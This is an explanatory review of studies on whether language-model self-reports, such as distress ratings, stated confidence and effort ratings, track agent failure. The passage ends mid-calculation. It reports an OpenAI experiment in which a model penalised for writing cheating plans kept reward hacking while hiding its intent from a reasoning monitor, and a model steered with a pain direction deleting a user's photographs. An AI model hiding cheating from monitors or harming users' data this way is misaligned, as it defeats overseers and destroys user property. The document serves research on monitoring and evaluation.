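In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) designed a test of semantic invariance and ran it on four leading models of late 2025. A self-report is semantically invariant if it stays the same when the language around a task changes but the task does not.

The agent's task is to submit data to a validator that rejects every submission, each time with a new requirement. Nobody tells the agent that it can't succeed. Szeider chose an impossible task because real progress on a difficult one would give the agent a good reason to report less strain. The agent never makes progress here, so the state of the task stays fixed.

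With every tool call, the agent must report a word or phrase for its current state and a rating of "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

The agent's second tool is a placebo. It is described as a way to clear internal caches and return the system to a neutral state, recommended for when the agent notices strain, but it only returns a message that the reset is complete. The control runs replace it with a neutral tool, which is described as a system status check and returns a message that all services are running normally.

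Szeider ran each model ten times with the reset tool and ten times with the neutral one, for about 4,000 tool calls in total. The models decided when to use the second tool. Szeider compared the rating given with each use to the rating given at the next call. Over 283 uses of the reset tool, the rating fell by an average of 1.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39), although every submission before and after failed.

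Three further sets of runs varied the wording. The table gives the average change in the rating after the second tool in all five conditions:

| Model | Reset tool | Neutral tool | Soothing description only | Soothing reply only | Told to ignore the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.49 | 0.00 | −0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −0.90 | tool never used |
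| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.61 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.59 | −0.63 | −1.12 |

The 1.17-point drop somewhat overstates the placebo's effect. If an agent uses the reset tool when its rating is unusually high, its next rating will probably be lower whatever the tool does (regression to the mean). The neutral tool gives an estimate of this effect, and adjusting for it leaves a drop of 0.87 points, give or take 0.40. For GPT-5.1 alone, the adjusted drop is indistinguishable from zero, but its ratings started at about 2 and had little room to fall.

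Even this allowance may be too small. Only the reset tool's description recommends it for moments of strain, so its use may be more concentrated at those moments than the neutral tool's. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem, because Szeider decided which tool each session offered. Ratings rose between the first ten calls and the calls after the fortieth in every group, but they rose less when the reset tool was available, by 0.65 points instead of 1.60 for Opus 4.5 and by 0.47 instead of 1.74 for GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed hardly any difference. Grok 4 showed a large one, but it used 32% of its calls for resets and so received fewer rejections.

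Opus 4.5's rating rose by 1.60 points over a whole neutral session of rejections, and a single call to the placebo, a tool that does nothing, lowered it by 1.48. The placebo lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating by twice its rise in the neutral sessions, Grok 4's by half its rise, and GPT-5.1's by about a fifth. An operator who saw Opus 4.5's rating fall by a point and a half could not tell whether the agent had solved its problem or had only called the placebo tool.

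The two columns with only one soothing part are ablations, which remove one ingredient of an experiment to see whether the effect survives. The soothing description alone produced an average drop of 1.29 points, as large as the full treatment did. The soothing reply alone had no effect on GPT-5.1 and about the same effect on Grok 4 as the neutral tool, but it worked as well as the description for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither ablation fully removed its ingredient, because the plainer description still promised a "fresh start" and the plainer reply still announced a reset.

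The models may have lowered their ratings because the description implies that they ought to feel better, so Szeider added an instruction that such language was cosmetic and that the ratings should depend only on whether submissions were succeeding. Grok 4's ratings dropped nearly as much as before. The table shows an even larger drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but one unusual run distorts that estimate, and the plain average over all uses is 1.71. Opus 4.5 stopped using the reset tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a firm result. Telling a model to disregard the wording is therefore not a reliable fix.

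The free-text labels changed much less than the numerical ratings. Positive words such as "calm" made up 34.5% of the labels before a reset and 39.4% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the healthcare simulation, the ratings also changed a lot while the prose changed little.

Szeider leaves open what happened inside the models. Perhaps nothing changed, and they wrote what the description called for. Or perhaps the description did alter their processing and they reported this accurately, as a patient who feels better after a sugar pill truthfully reports less pain. The distinction matters for the welfare of AI systems but is less important to an operator, because in both cases the rating changed although the task did not.

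Szeider recommends the same test for any self-report that someone plans to rely on, for example by showing the agent a "calibration complete" message and watching its stated confidence. The tester should insert the message at randomly chosen steps, which removes the concern about regression to the mean, and should decide beforehand how large a shift would matter. A change that is not statistically significant does not prove invariance. GPT-5.1's change after the neutral tool was −0.08 ± 0.40, which is compatible with a drop of nearly half a point.

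### Reading the state before and after the question

Martorell and Bianchi approached the problem from inside the model. While a language model processes a token, it holds a long list of numbers known as activations, and a probe is a formula that estimates a property of the model's state from them. To build a probe for wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer about 20 neutral questions twice, once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad. The difference between the average activations in the two cases, after scaling, gives a direction v. For any token with activations h, the score is

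s = h · v

which is high when the activations point towards "happy" and low when they point towards "sad". They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. None of these is workload, though focus comes fairly close.

At every turn of 100 conversations per model, they asked the model a question such as how happy it was right now, on a scale from 0 to 9. They recorded the rating and then deleted the exchange, so the conversation continued as if nobody had asked. They read the probe over the model's last reply before the question, and again at the point where the model began its answer.

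The models' ratings of their own states were only weakly related to the probe scores taken before the question, which they should have tracked. When that probe score was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the concept. For the probe score taken after the question, the corresponding increase was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. Over the ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of those states rose.

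To measure the effect of the question itself, Martorell and Bianchi also read the probe at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, which did not follow a rating question. This score typically differed from the score after the rating question by 3.1 standard deviations. They write that the question displaces the state, meaning that when the model chooses a number, its activations differ from what they would have been without the question. Scores at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a correlation of 0.50, but the score after the question and the score at the next ordinary reply had a correlation of only 0.12.

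Asking a model about its happiness shifted the probe scores, but asking how long its last reply had been shifted them just as much, so the shift does not show that the question made the model happier or sadder. Part of the shift may reflect the format, since the probes learned from prose replies and the model was about to write a single digit. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later reading may mix the model's state with the rating it is preparing. The earlier state could also survive in the activations of earlier tokens, which a model can still use when it answers, but they found no strong evidence that the models did so. They deleted the exchange, so the experiment does not show whether such questions also change the agent's work.

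The reliability of these results depends on the probes. The researchers checked them by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. Another model then compared pairs of replies and picked the one with the intended tone in 63% to 97% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Steering also changed the models' self-ratings, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so these ratings depend on something inside the model.

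But the reports depend only loosely on the state they describe. A rating was more closely correlated with the probe for its own concept than with any of the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept, where 8 would be expected by chance. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated almost as closely with their ratings of the user as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person.

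The probes were trained on models told to play a role, so they may track the tone of a reply more than any underlying condition. The probes for focus and interest separated test sentences much less sharply than the one for wellbeing. The largest of the eight models had 27 billion parameters, and all ran in compressed form. Within this range, larger models' ratings followed the earlier state no better than smaller models' ratings did, but extending that finding to today's leading models would be a guess. Applying it to stated confidence would also require a separate test. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models form a representation of confidence while they write an answer and hold it until someone asks.

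### States that models do not report

A model may also fail to report a state that affects its behavior. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a direction that other researchers had extracted from descriptions of pain to the activations of three open models during neutral tasks. The models then chose from five options to describe what, if anything, had changed. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the three, did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with the pain direction.

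The information was available to the models when they began their reports, since a probe at that point distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The state also affected choices. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials under the pain direction and in at most 29% under a sadness direction.

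Developers often train models to deny having feelings, which might explain why the models did not report the state. Ferrara tested this with a released add-on that removes the habit. It moved the smaller Qwen model's answers towards a single non-emotional option in every condition, including the one with nothing added, and did not lead it to name pain. With another add-on, which Ferrara trained specifically to report the state, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were right on every new task. So those models could learn to report the state, but did not do so without that training.

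Other experiments have had somewhat better results. As Ferrara recounts, Lindsey found that commercial models sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, and Lederman and Mahowald found that open models detect a change more readily than they identify it. An inserted state may differ from one that arises during a long, difficult task, so none of these experiments settles whether an agent can detect its own overload. They do mean that a lack of strain in the agent's prose, as in the healthcare simulation, is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

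Training can make a model less likely to disclose a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*, Landymore reports that OpenAI's researchers used one model to check another's reasoning for plans to cheat, which were often explicit ("Let's hack"). When the researchers penalized these thoughts during training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention, and the monitoring model could not detect the cheating.

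That experiment did not involve overload, but the same risk applies to reports of overload. A tester can check a model's work for cheating even if the model doesn't disclose it, but strain leaves no comparable trace. Training an agent to sound composed might stop its load readings from rising with the load without reducing its errors. The developer would find this out only by raising the load again and checking whether the readings still changed.

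### Prediction without introspection

An agent's overload reading can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. Suppose an agent looks back over its transcript, finds five error messages and picks a high number. An outsider could have seen the same messages, but if runs with five error messages tend to fail, the number is still a good warning. Martorell and Bianchi cite Singh and colleagues, who matched the results of several apparent demonstrations of introspection using simple classifiers that saw only the model's input. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about a model's inner states, but an operator who only wants to know which run to check can still use a reading that predicts failure.

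Szeider's results don't refute this defense, because every run in that experiment failed, leaving no successful runs for comparison. A rating that falls after a placebo might still be higher in failed work than in successful work on ordinary tasks with an unchanging set of tools. Ratings of effort might be too, and they can be tested directly against errors.

But the defense raises the standard that the reading has to meet. If the agent's number comes from the transcript, the operator can get one from there too, without interrupting the agent, by counting error messages or having a second model read the log. Ferrara's experiment included a similar comparison, in which the model reread its own altered answer with nothing added to its activations and reported on it again. For 106 of 108 combinations of model, wording, emotion and strength, in every trial where the model named the emotion with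 the direction present, it also named it from the text alone. An operator could likewise give a fresh copy of the model the transcript of each run and ask for a load rating. If the copy's ratings predict failures as well as the agent's own, the agent's self-reports add nothing.

A reading that depends on the transcript also depends on how other people write. If the operator freezes the prompts and tool descriptions, the record of past outcomes should remain a fair guide. But an agent that browses the web or uses another company's tools will keep encountering new language, some of it soothing. Martorell and Bianchi cite a related finding by Kocielnik and colleagues, who report that whether self-reports predict a model's behavior depends on whether researchers collect both in the same context.

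An easy safeguard is to track how often warnings appear as well as how often they are right. In the invented example, 40% of warnings came true both before and after the change to the tool description, but the number of warnings fell from 150 per 1,000 runs to 75. That drop would have given the operator a clear sign of trouble.

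## Which self-reports distinguish failed work from successful work

Counting warnings can show that a readout has changed, but not whether it was ever useful. To test its usefulness, the tester collects the same self-report from every run, scores each outcome without looking at the report, and compares the reports from failed and successful runs.

In one version of the invented agent's readout, the stated risk of failure is 90% with a warning and 50% without. The average stated risk is 74% for the 100 failed runs, 60 of which had a warning, and 54% for the 900 successful runs, 90 of which had a warning. Both averages are far too high, but the operator can use the 20-point gap between them. A few extreme readings can create a gap between averages, so testers usually also report the AUROC, which is 0.75 here.

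The tester has to decide exactly what to ask before the test. The prompt in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) asks a model whether a customer-service agent completed its task, yes or no, and how likely that verdict is to be right. A "no" with a probability of 0.9 therefore means a 10% chance that the agent succeeded. A tester who forgot to convert the number would count the most confident predictions of failure as confident predictions of success.

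The wording of the question also affects how confident a model says it is. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, showed two models their own answers to 100 trivia questions and asked for their confidence again in different words with the same meaning. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Some warnings therefore appear or disappear because of the phrasing alone, so a tester should keep the phrasing fixed or average the scores over several versions.

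### Effort and ability compared with confidence

Most tests use a model's stated confidence, but other self-ratings may work better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare confidence with six other ratings on 38 tasks from eight domains, including coding, science and understanding people. They divide the tasks into a standard set and a hard set. They count high reported effort as a prediction of failure.

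Ratings of effort and ability were usually the best predictors. On the standard tasks, the best single rating had an AUROC 0.10 higher than confidence for the proprietary models and 0.08 higher for the open ones. On the hard tasks, the differences were 0.07 and 0.09. These differences somewhat overstate the advantage over confidence, because picking the best rating after seeing the scores tends to favor ratings that did well partly by luck.

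A second analysis avoids that problem by asking what each rating adds to confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts failure from confidence alone, added one more rating, and measured the improvement with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a model with no predictors)

The score for how well the ratings predict errors is 0 if they don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Adding ratings of effort raised the score by up to 0.11 on the standard tasks and 0.14 on the hard ones. Ratings of pleasantness, esteem and relevance to the model's goals added almost nothing. An operator who wants to predict errors can probably leave out questions about how the model feels.

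Asking a model to rate its effort or ability also takes less compute than more elaborate ways of asking for its confidence. On some of the tasks, the researchers had models reason before rating themselves, rate each step separately, or give four candidate answers with a confidence for each. GPT-5.2 mini reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with the last two methods, and 0.89 when it only rated its ability.

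A simple average of all the ratings predicted failure worse than confidence alone, by 7 to 12 points of AUROC, because it counted the useless ratings as much as the useful ones. A machine-learning method that weighted the ratings by past outcomes gained 5 to 17 points, but only an operator with a record of outcomes can use it.

Models' reports of effort predicted failure best on tasks that require reasoning, while their reports of confidence and ability more often did best on tasks that require recalling a fact. A model can retrieve a wrong fact with as little effort as a right one, which may explain the difference. Failures of recall were also easier to predict overall.

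Effort ratings largely kept their predictive value after the researchers controlled for an outside rating of difficulty and for the length of the prompt and answer, which suggests that they don't merely reflect how hard a task looks to anyone. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the rating depends on more than the task description. Effort is therefore a promising candidate, but nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers that the model had already given, and none of it concerns an agent hours into a piece of work.

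### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Kaddour and colleagues ran the most detailed test on longer work. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes that average 107 lines across four files. An attempt could take about 15 minutes and succeeded if it passed existing tests.

Another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw the task and could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the agent's progress at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change), once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to look for bugs first.

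These were the average estimates, in percent:

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

All but one of the averages are too high. Overconfidence alone would not stop the estimates from ranking the runs, but they did that poorly as well. The table below gives the AUROC, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers report them:

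| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of these intervals lies wholly above 0.5. For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewer could see the patch. None of the three differences is statistically significant, but the pattern still needs explaining. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer.

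One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know an exact name in another program's code. The patch failed, even though the assessor, after seeing it, wrote that the logic seemed sound and raised its estimate to 82%.

A fall in confidence during the work is a poor warning of failure, because confidence fell about equally in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. It fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, and the average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so an operator who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped somewhat more of the successful ones. Gemini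 is a possible exception, with an AUROC of 0.64 from the halfway point. But it had only 22 successes, and an interval as wide as the one for its bug-finding reviews would reach down to about 0.5.

An assessor that is a separate instance of the model doesn't know which approaches the agent tried and abandoned before producing a patch. Its estimate is a self-report only in the sense that one copy of a model is judging another. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, questioned the working model itself after every step of similar coding tasks. The Claude Sonnet models in their test grew more confident on average as they worked. Because the models and tasks were different, this comparison can't show that the assessor's position caused its loss of confidence, but a tester should not assume that the two ways of asking are interchangeable.

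Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the assessors favored their own model's work. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favoritism can't be the main reason.

Asking all three models did not help much either. Before the work, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

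### Lower estimates or better ones

The prompt to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. It may have lowered every estimate by the same amount, which would bring the average estimate closer to the true success rate but leave the runs in the same order, so the operator would be no better at picking out failures. Or it may have lowered the estimates more for failed attempts than for successful ones, which would widen the gap between the two groups and make failures easier to pick out.

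To distinguish these cases, subtract the bug-finding estimate from the ordinary one for each attempt, and average the drop separately for successes and failures:

| Model | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

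For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only made the model more pessimistic. Adjusting the ordinary estimates with a formula fitted to past outcomes gives the same benefit, and Kaddour and colleagues found that this reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The low error doesn't show that the adjusted estimates are informative, because the formula moves estimates that barely separate successes from failures close to the base rate, like the constant 10% forecast.

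For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failures, as a better warning would produce, but with so few tasks, chance could explain either difference. The prompt did help with one failed patch, which was meant to make a book catalog return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs read further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

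An operator should run this comparison before paying for bug-finding reviews, which cost more than twice as much per task as ordinary reviews ($0.52 compared with $0.23). Better calibration alone would not justify the expense. If estimates below a 70% chance of success counted as warnings, ordinary reviews across the three models would have flagged 28% of the failed attempts, and bug-finding reviews would have flagged 55%. But for a model like GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell as much for successes as for failures, false alarms would have risen too.

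### Why confidence works better for answers than for agents

Stated confidence seems to distinguish failure from success much better when the task is to answer a question. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.92 for four GPT models on medical questions.

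The highest of these scores depend on very few errors. The two models in the trivia test made nine and eight mistakes. GPT-5, which had the AUROC of 0.92 on the medical questions, made about six errors on 108 questions (94% correct). GPT-5 nano, which had the lowest AUROC on those questions, made about 31. A harder set of questions would be a better test because it would produce more errors, though the scores would probably be lower.

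*ConfidenceBench* (2026) has more data, and comparing its Brier scores with a constant forecast of each model's accuracy gives skill scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score at 0.103. Claude's skill is 0.44 and Gemini's is 0.28, because Gemini answered more questions correctly, which makes its constant forecast more accurate. The weakest model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, has a skill of −0.48. By the same calculation, all the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected before and after the coding work have negative skill, and the best has −0.32.

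Results for customer-service agents resemble those for the coding agents. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of Qwen3.5-27B on simulated airline and retail tasks and obtained AUROCs of 0.485 and 0.523. Stated confidence was therefore no better than guessing. They also scored the runs at random, which should give 0.5 on average, and got 0.441 and 0.472, so chance alone can move these figures by several hundredths. Oh and colleagues found somewhat higher AUROCs, from 0.52 to 0.69, on similar tasks.

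These comparisons mix different models and methods. An independent researcher partly avoided this problem by testing the same two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on both question answering and software repair. The study evaluated confidence gating, which sends an agent's decision to a person if its stated confidence is low. Across 2,004 decisions, stated confidence helped distinguish failures from successes on three sets of questions, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions, but was of little use on software repairs. The researcher considers this difference more reliable than the exact figures, which seems right given that the study covered only two models and four benchmarks.

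*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) proposes that the kind of work matters because stated confidence separates failures from successes well when the failure is visible in the finished work. Its clearest case is ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. A failed run ends with the chore visibly undone, so nearly every method of spotting failures scores close to perfectly, and the operator learns nothing from a warning. But a faulty patch can look just like a correct one. The same explanation could also account for the browser agent that reported an unexpected login page but never a wrong count.

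When failures are silent, the paper recommends looking up similar past tasks and checking how often they succeeded. In ALFWorld, this gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 before the agent took its first step. An operator with a good log can do this without asking the agent to assess itself.

Newer agents can do better than the coding results suggest. *EarthRecord* (2026) had agents answer questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images, and each agent reported a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer:

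| Model | AUROC | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The improvement may come from the models, or from the task, which ends in a short answer instead of a patch. Some of it also reflects the models' ability to recognize hard questions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was less confident and less accurate on questions that required reading a map than on those it could compute from the records. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only each task's failure rate reached an AUROC of 0.90 on two coding tasks, so recognizing difficulty alone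 can produce a high score.

The models in the satellite test also differ widely in how often they state high confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 stated a confidence of 0.9 or more in 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1% and was right in 85% of those. Each model needs its own threshold for human review, because sending every answer below 0.9 to a person would mean reviewing about 98% of Claude's answers and 11% of Gemini's.

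### Declining to answer

A model that says "I don't know" gives a warning without stating a number. RadLE 2.0, a 200-case radiology benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, rewards models for doing this when appropriate. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or declines to answer. A highly confident diagnosis earns full points if correct and loses the same number if wrong, while declining scores zero. A highly confident answer is therefore better than declining only if it is more likely right than wrong.

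Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses, and its accuracy was close to the radiologists', but it did not lead once the scoring deducted points for confident errors. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. The open models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at passing uncertain cases to a person.

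General knowledge tests show an even wider spread. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining on questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

If declining counts as a warning, these rates look like one minus the sensitivity, which would be 96% for Gemini 4 Argon and 41% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, just as the "always warn" rule catches every failure. The rate doesn't measure how many correct answers are lost when a model declines. The Decoder reports that Muse Spark 1.1 nearly halved its rate by refusing more often, which could reflect better judgment or just more caution.

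Telling these apart requires knowing what the model would have answered, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran the hard tasks twice, once forcing every model to answer and once allowing it to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when forced to answer. When allowed to decline, it was right on 32% of the questions it chose to answer. That figure rose to 39% when the model first had to consider how much effort the question would take, but only to 35% when it first considered its confidence. This is the best evidence that considering effort is useful before an answer as well as after it.

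The researchers also scored the decisions to decline with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.59 when it considered effort first. However, because 72% of its forced answers were wrong, declining every question would have given an F1 of 0.84 (100% sensitivity, 72% PPV). A high F1 on hard tasks therefore doesn't show good judgment unless accuracy on the answered questions also rises.

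Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever declined to answer in this experiment, and its accuracy rose by less than one point. But the ratings it gave before answering did help separate the questions it would get right from the others. An operator could have used that information by applying a threshold to the ratings.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training may help models that predict their own success poorly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

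The researchers then examined what the models had learned. They compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favors one option, right or wrong:

Consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. Only a prediction that tracks accuracy can distinguish these two cases.

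On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions correlated closely with accuracy (0.99 for one model, Qwen3.5-9B). On medical questions about new topics, the same model's predictions correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it gave high estimates for many questions on which it reliably chose the wrong option. Across the ten models, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions matched consistency.

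The training seems to teach a model two things. It learns how well it does on familiar kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from a record of its results. It also learns to report how settled its answer is. That skill carries over to new subjects but misses errors when the wrong answer is settled, and an operator may need warnings about those errors most. Meyer and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked models the same question several times. Four of one model's nine errors came up every time.

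The experiment by Yax and colleagues provides limited evidence about self-reports. They trained an added component that reads a number from the model's activations, and a model with this component could no longer answer questions. They compared this number with one the untrained model stated in words, so part of the improvement may come from reading activations instead of asking the model.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 33 models that process images to predict their accuracy on whole kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading text. GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions averaged 86%, close to its actual average of 87%. But it predicted its lowest accuracy for searching high-resolution images, where it was right 94% of the time, one of its best results.

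Across the open models, the predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task in 52% of cases, compared with 94% for the average accuracy of the other models. Training models on their own results taught them their general level of accuracy, even for new kinds of task, but they still picked the harder of two new kinds in only 48% to 68% of cases.

An operator would therefore do better to check other models' results than to ask a model in advance where it is weak. Once a model began answering, however, the probability it assigned to its own answers, averaged over five questions of the same kind, partly tracked whether it was better or worse than other models at such questions. The confidence it stated in words after each answer gave little indication of this.

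Training can help agents too, within similar limits. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent's early estimates became more useful and its performance did not drop, but the estimates improved mainly because it learned which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail.

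### Whether models act on their stated confidence

Some systems depend on the agent to act on its own doubts, for instance by looking something up or asking for help. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested this with seven models. They asked each model for the probability of a future event, then showed it the odds in a prediction market and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own estimate favored, and some of the GPT models bet against their estimates more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so the difficulty wasn't the arithmetic.

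Another test offered the models a search tool that would give the correct answer to a trivia question, with instructions to use it only if they were unsure. A consistent model would search more often when its stated confidence was low. Most models did so to some extent, but Mistral Small's stated confidence had practically no relationship to whether it searched. Models with better-calibrated confidence were not much more consistent, with an average correlation between calibration and consistency of 0.17 across the experiments.

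Barkan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. The models' decisions were roughly what a rational agent with the same estimates and some aversion to risk would choose. But the estimates were too high, so the decisions were still worse than they could have been.

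The way the researchers asked may explain the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate and a decision about the same contract together, so the model could use the estimate when deciding. In the search test, Pal and colleagues asked for confidence in one conversation and offered the tool in another. Perhaps a model acts consistently with a number it has just written, but does not use that number unless prompted to give it. If so, an operator who wants low confidence to stop a run should have software compare the number with a threshold rather than rely on the agent to stop itself.

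Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to make better decisions without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. Over nine contracts, with the results of earlier ones in view, it learned to turn down about half of the offers, and its profits rose.

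## Telling a failing run from a difficult task

The invented agent's warning has an AUROC of 0.75. An agent could get that score by detecting that a run is going wrong, or merely by detecting that the task is hard. The tester groups the 1,000 runs by task to find out which.

Suppose all 100 failures occur on 10 hard tasks. The agent fails 10 of its 20 attempts at each of these tasks and succeeds in every attempt at the other 40.

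| | Failed runs | With a warning | Successful runs | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hard tasks | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 40 easy tasks | 0 | 0 | 800 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 900 | 90 |

On the hard tasks, half of the runs fail whether they contain a warning (60 of 120) or not (40 of 80). The warning appears in 60% of hard runs but in under 4% of easy ones. It is therefore a good sign that a task is hard, but it doesn't help predict which hard runs will fail.

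### Splitting the AUROC

The within-task AUROC measures this directly. It pairs failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model, so the difficulty of the task can't separate them. Suppose that in each hard task, 6 of the 10 failed runs and 6 of the 10 successful runs carry a warning. Of the task's 100 pairs, the warning ranks 24 correctly and 24 the wrong way round, and 52 are ties. That gives an AUROC of 0.5. The overall figure weights each task by its number of pairs:

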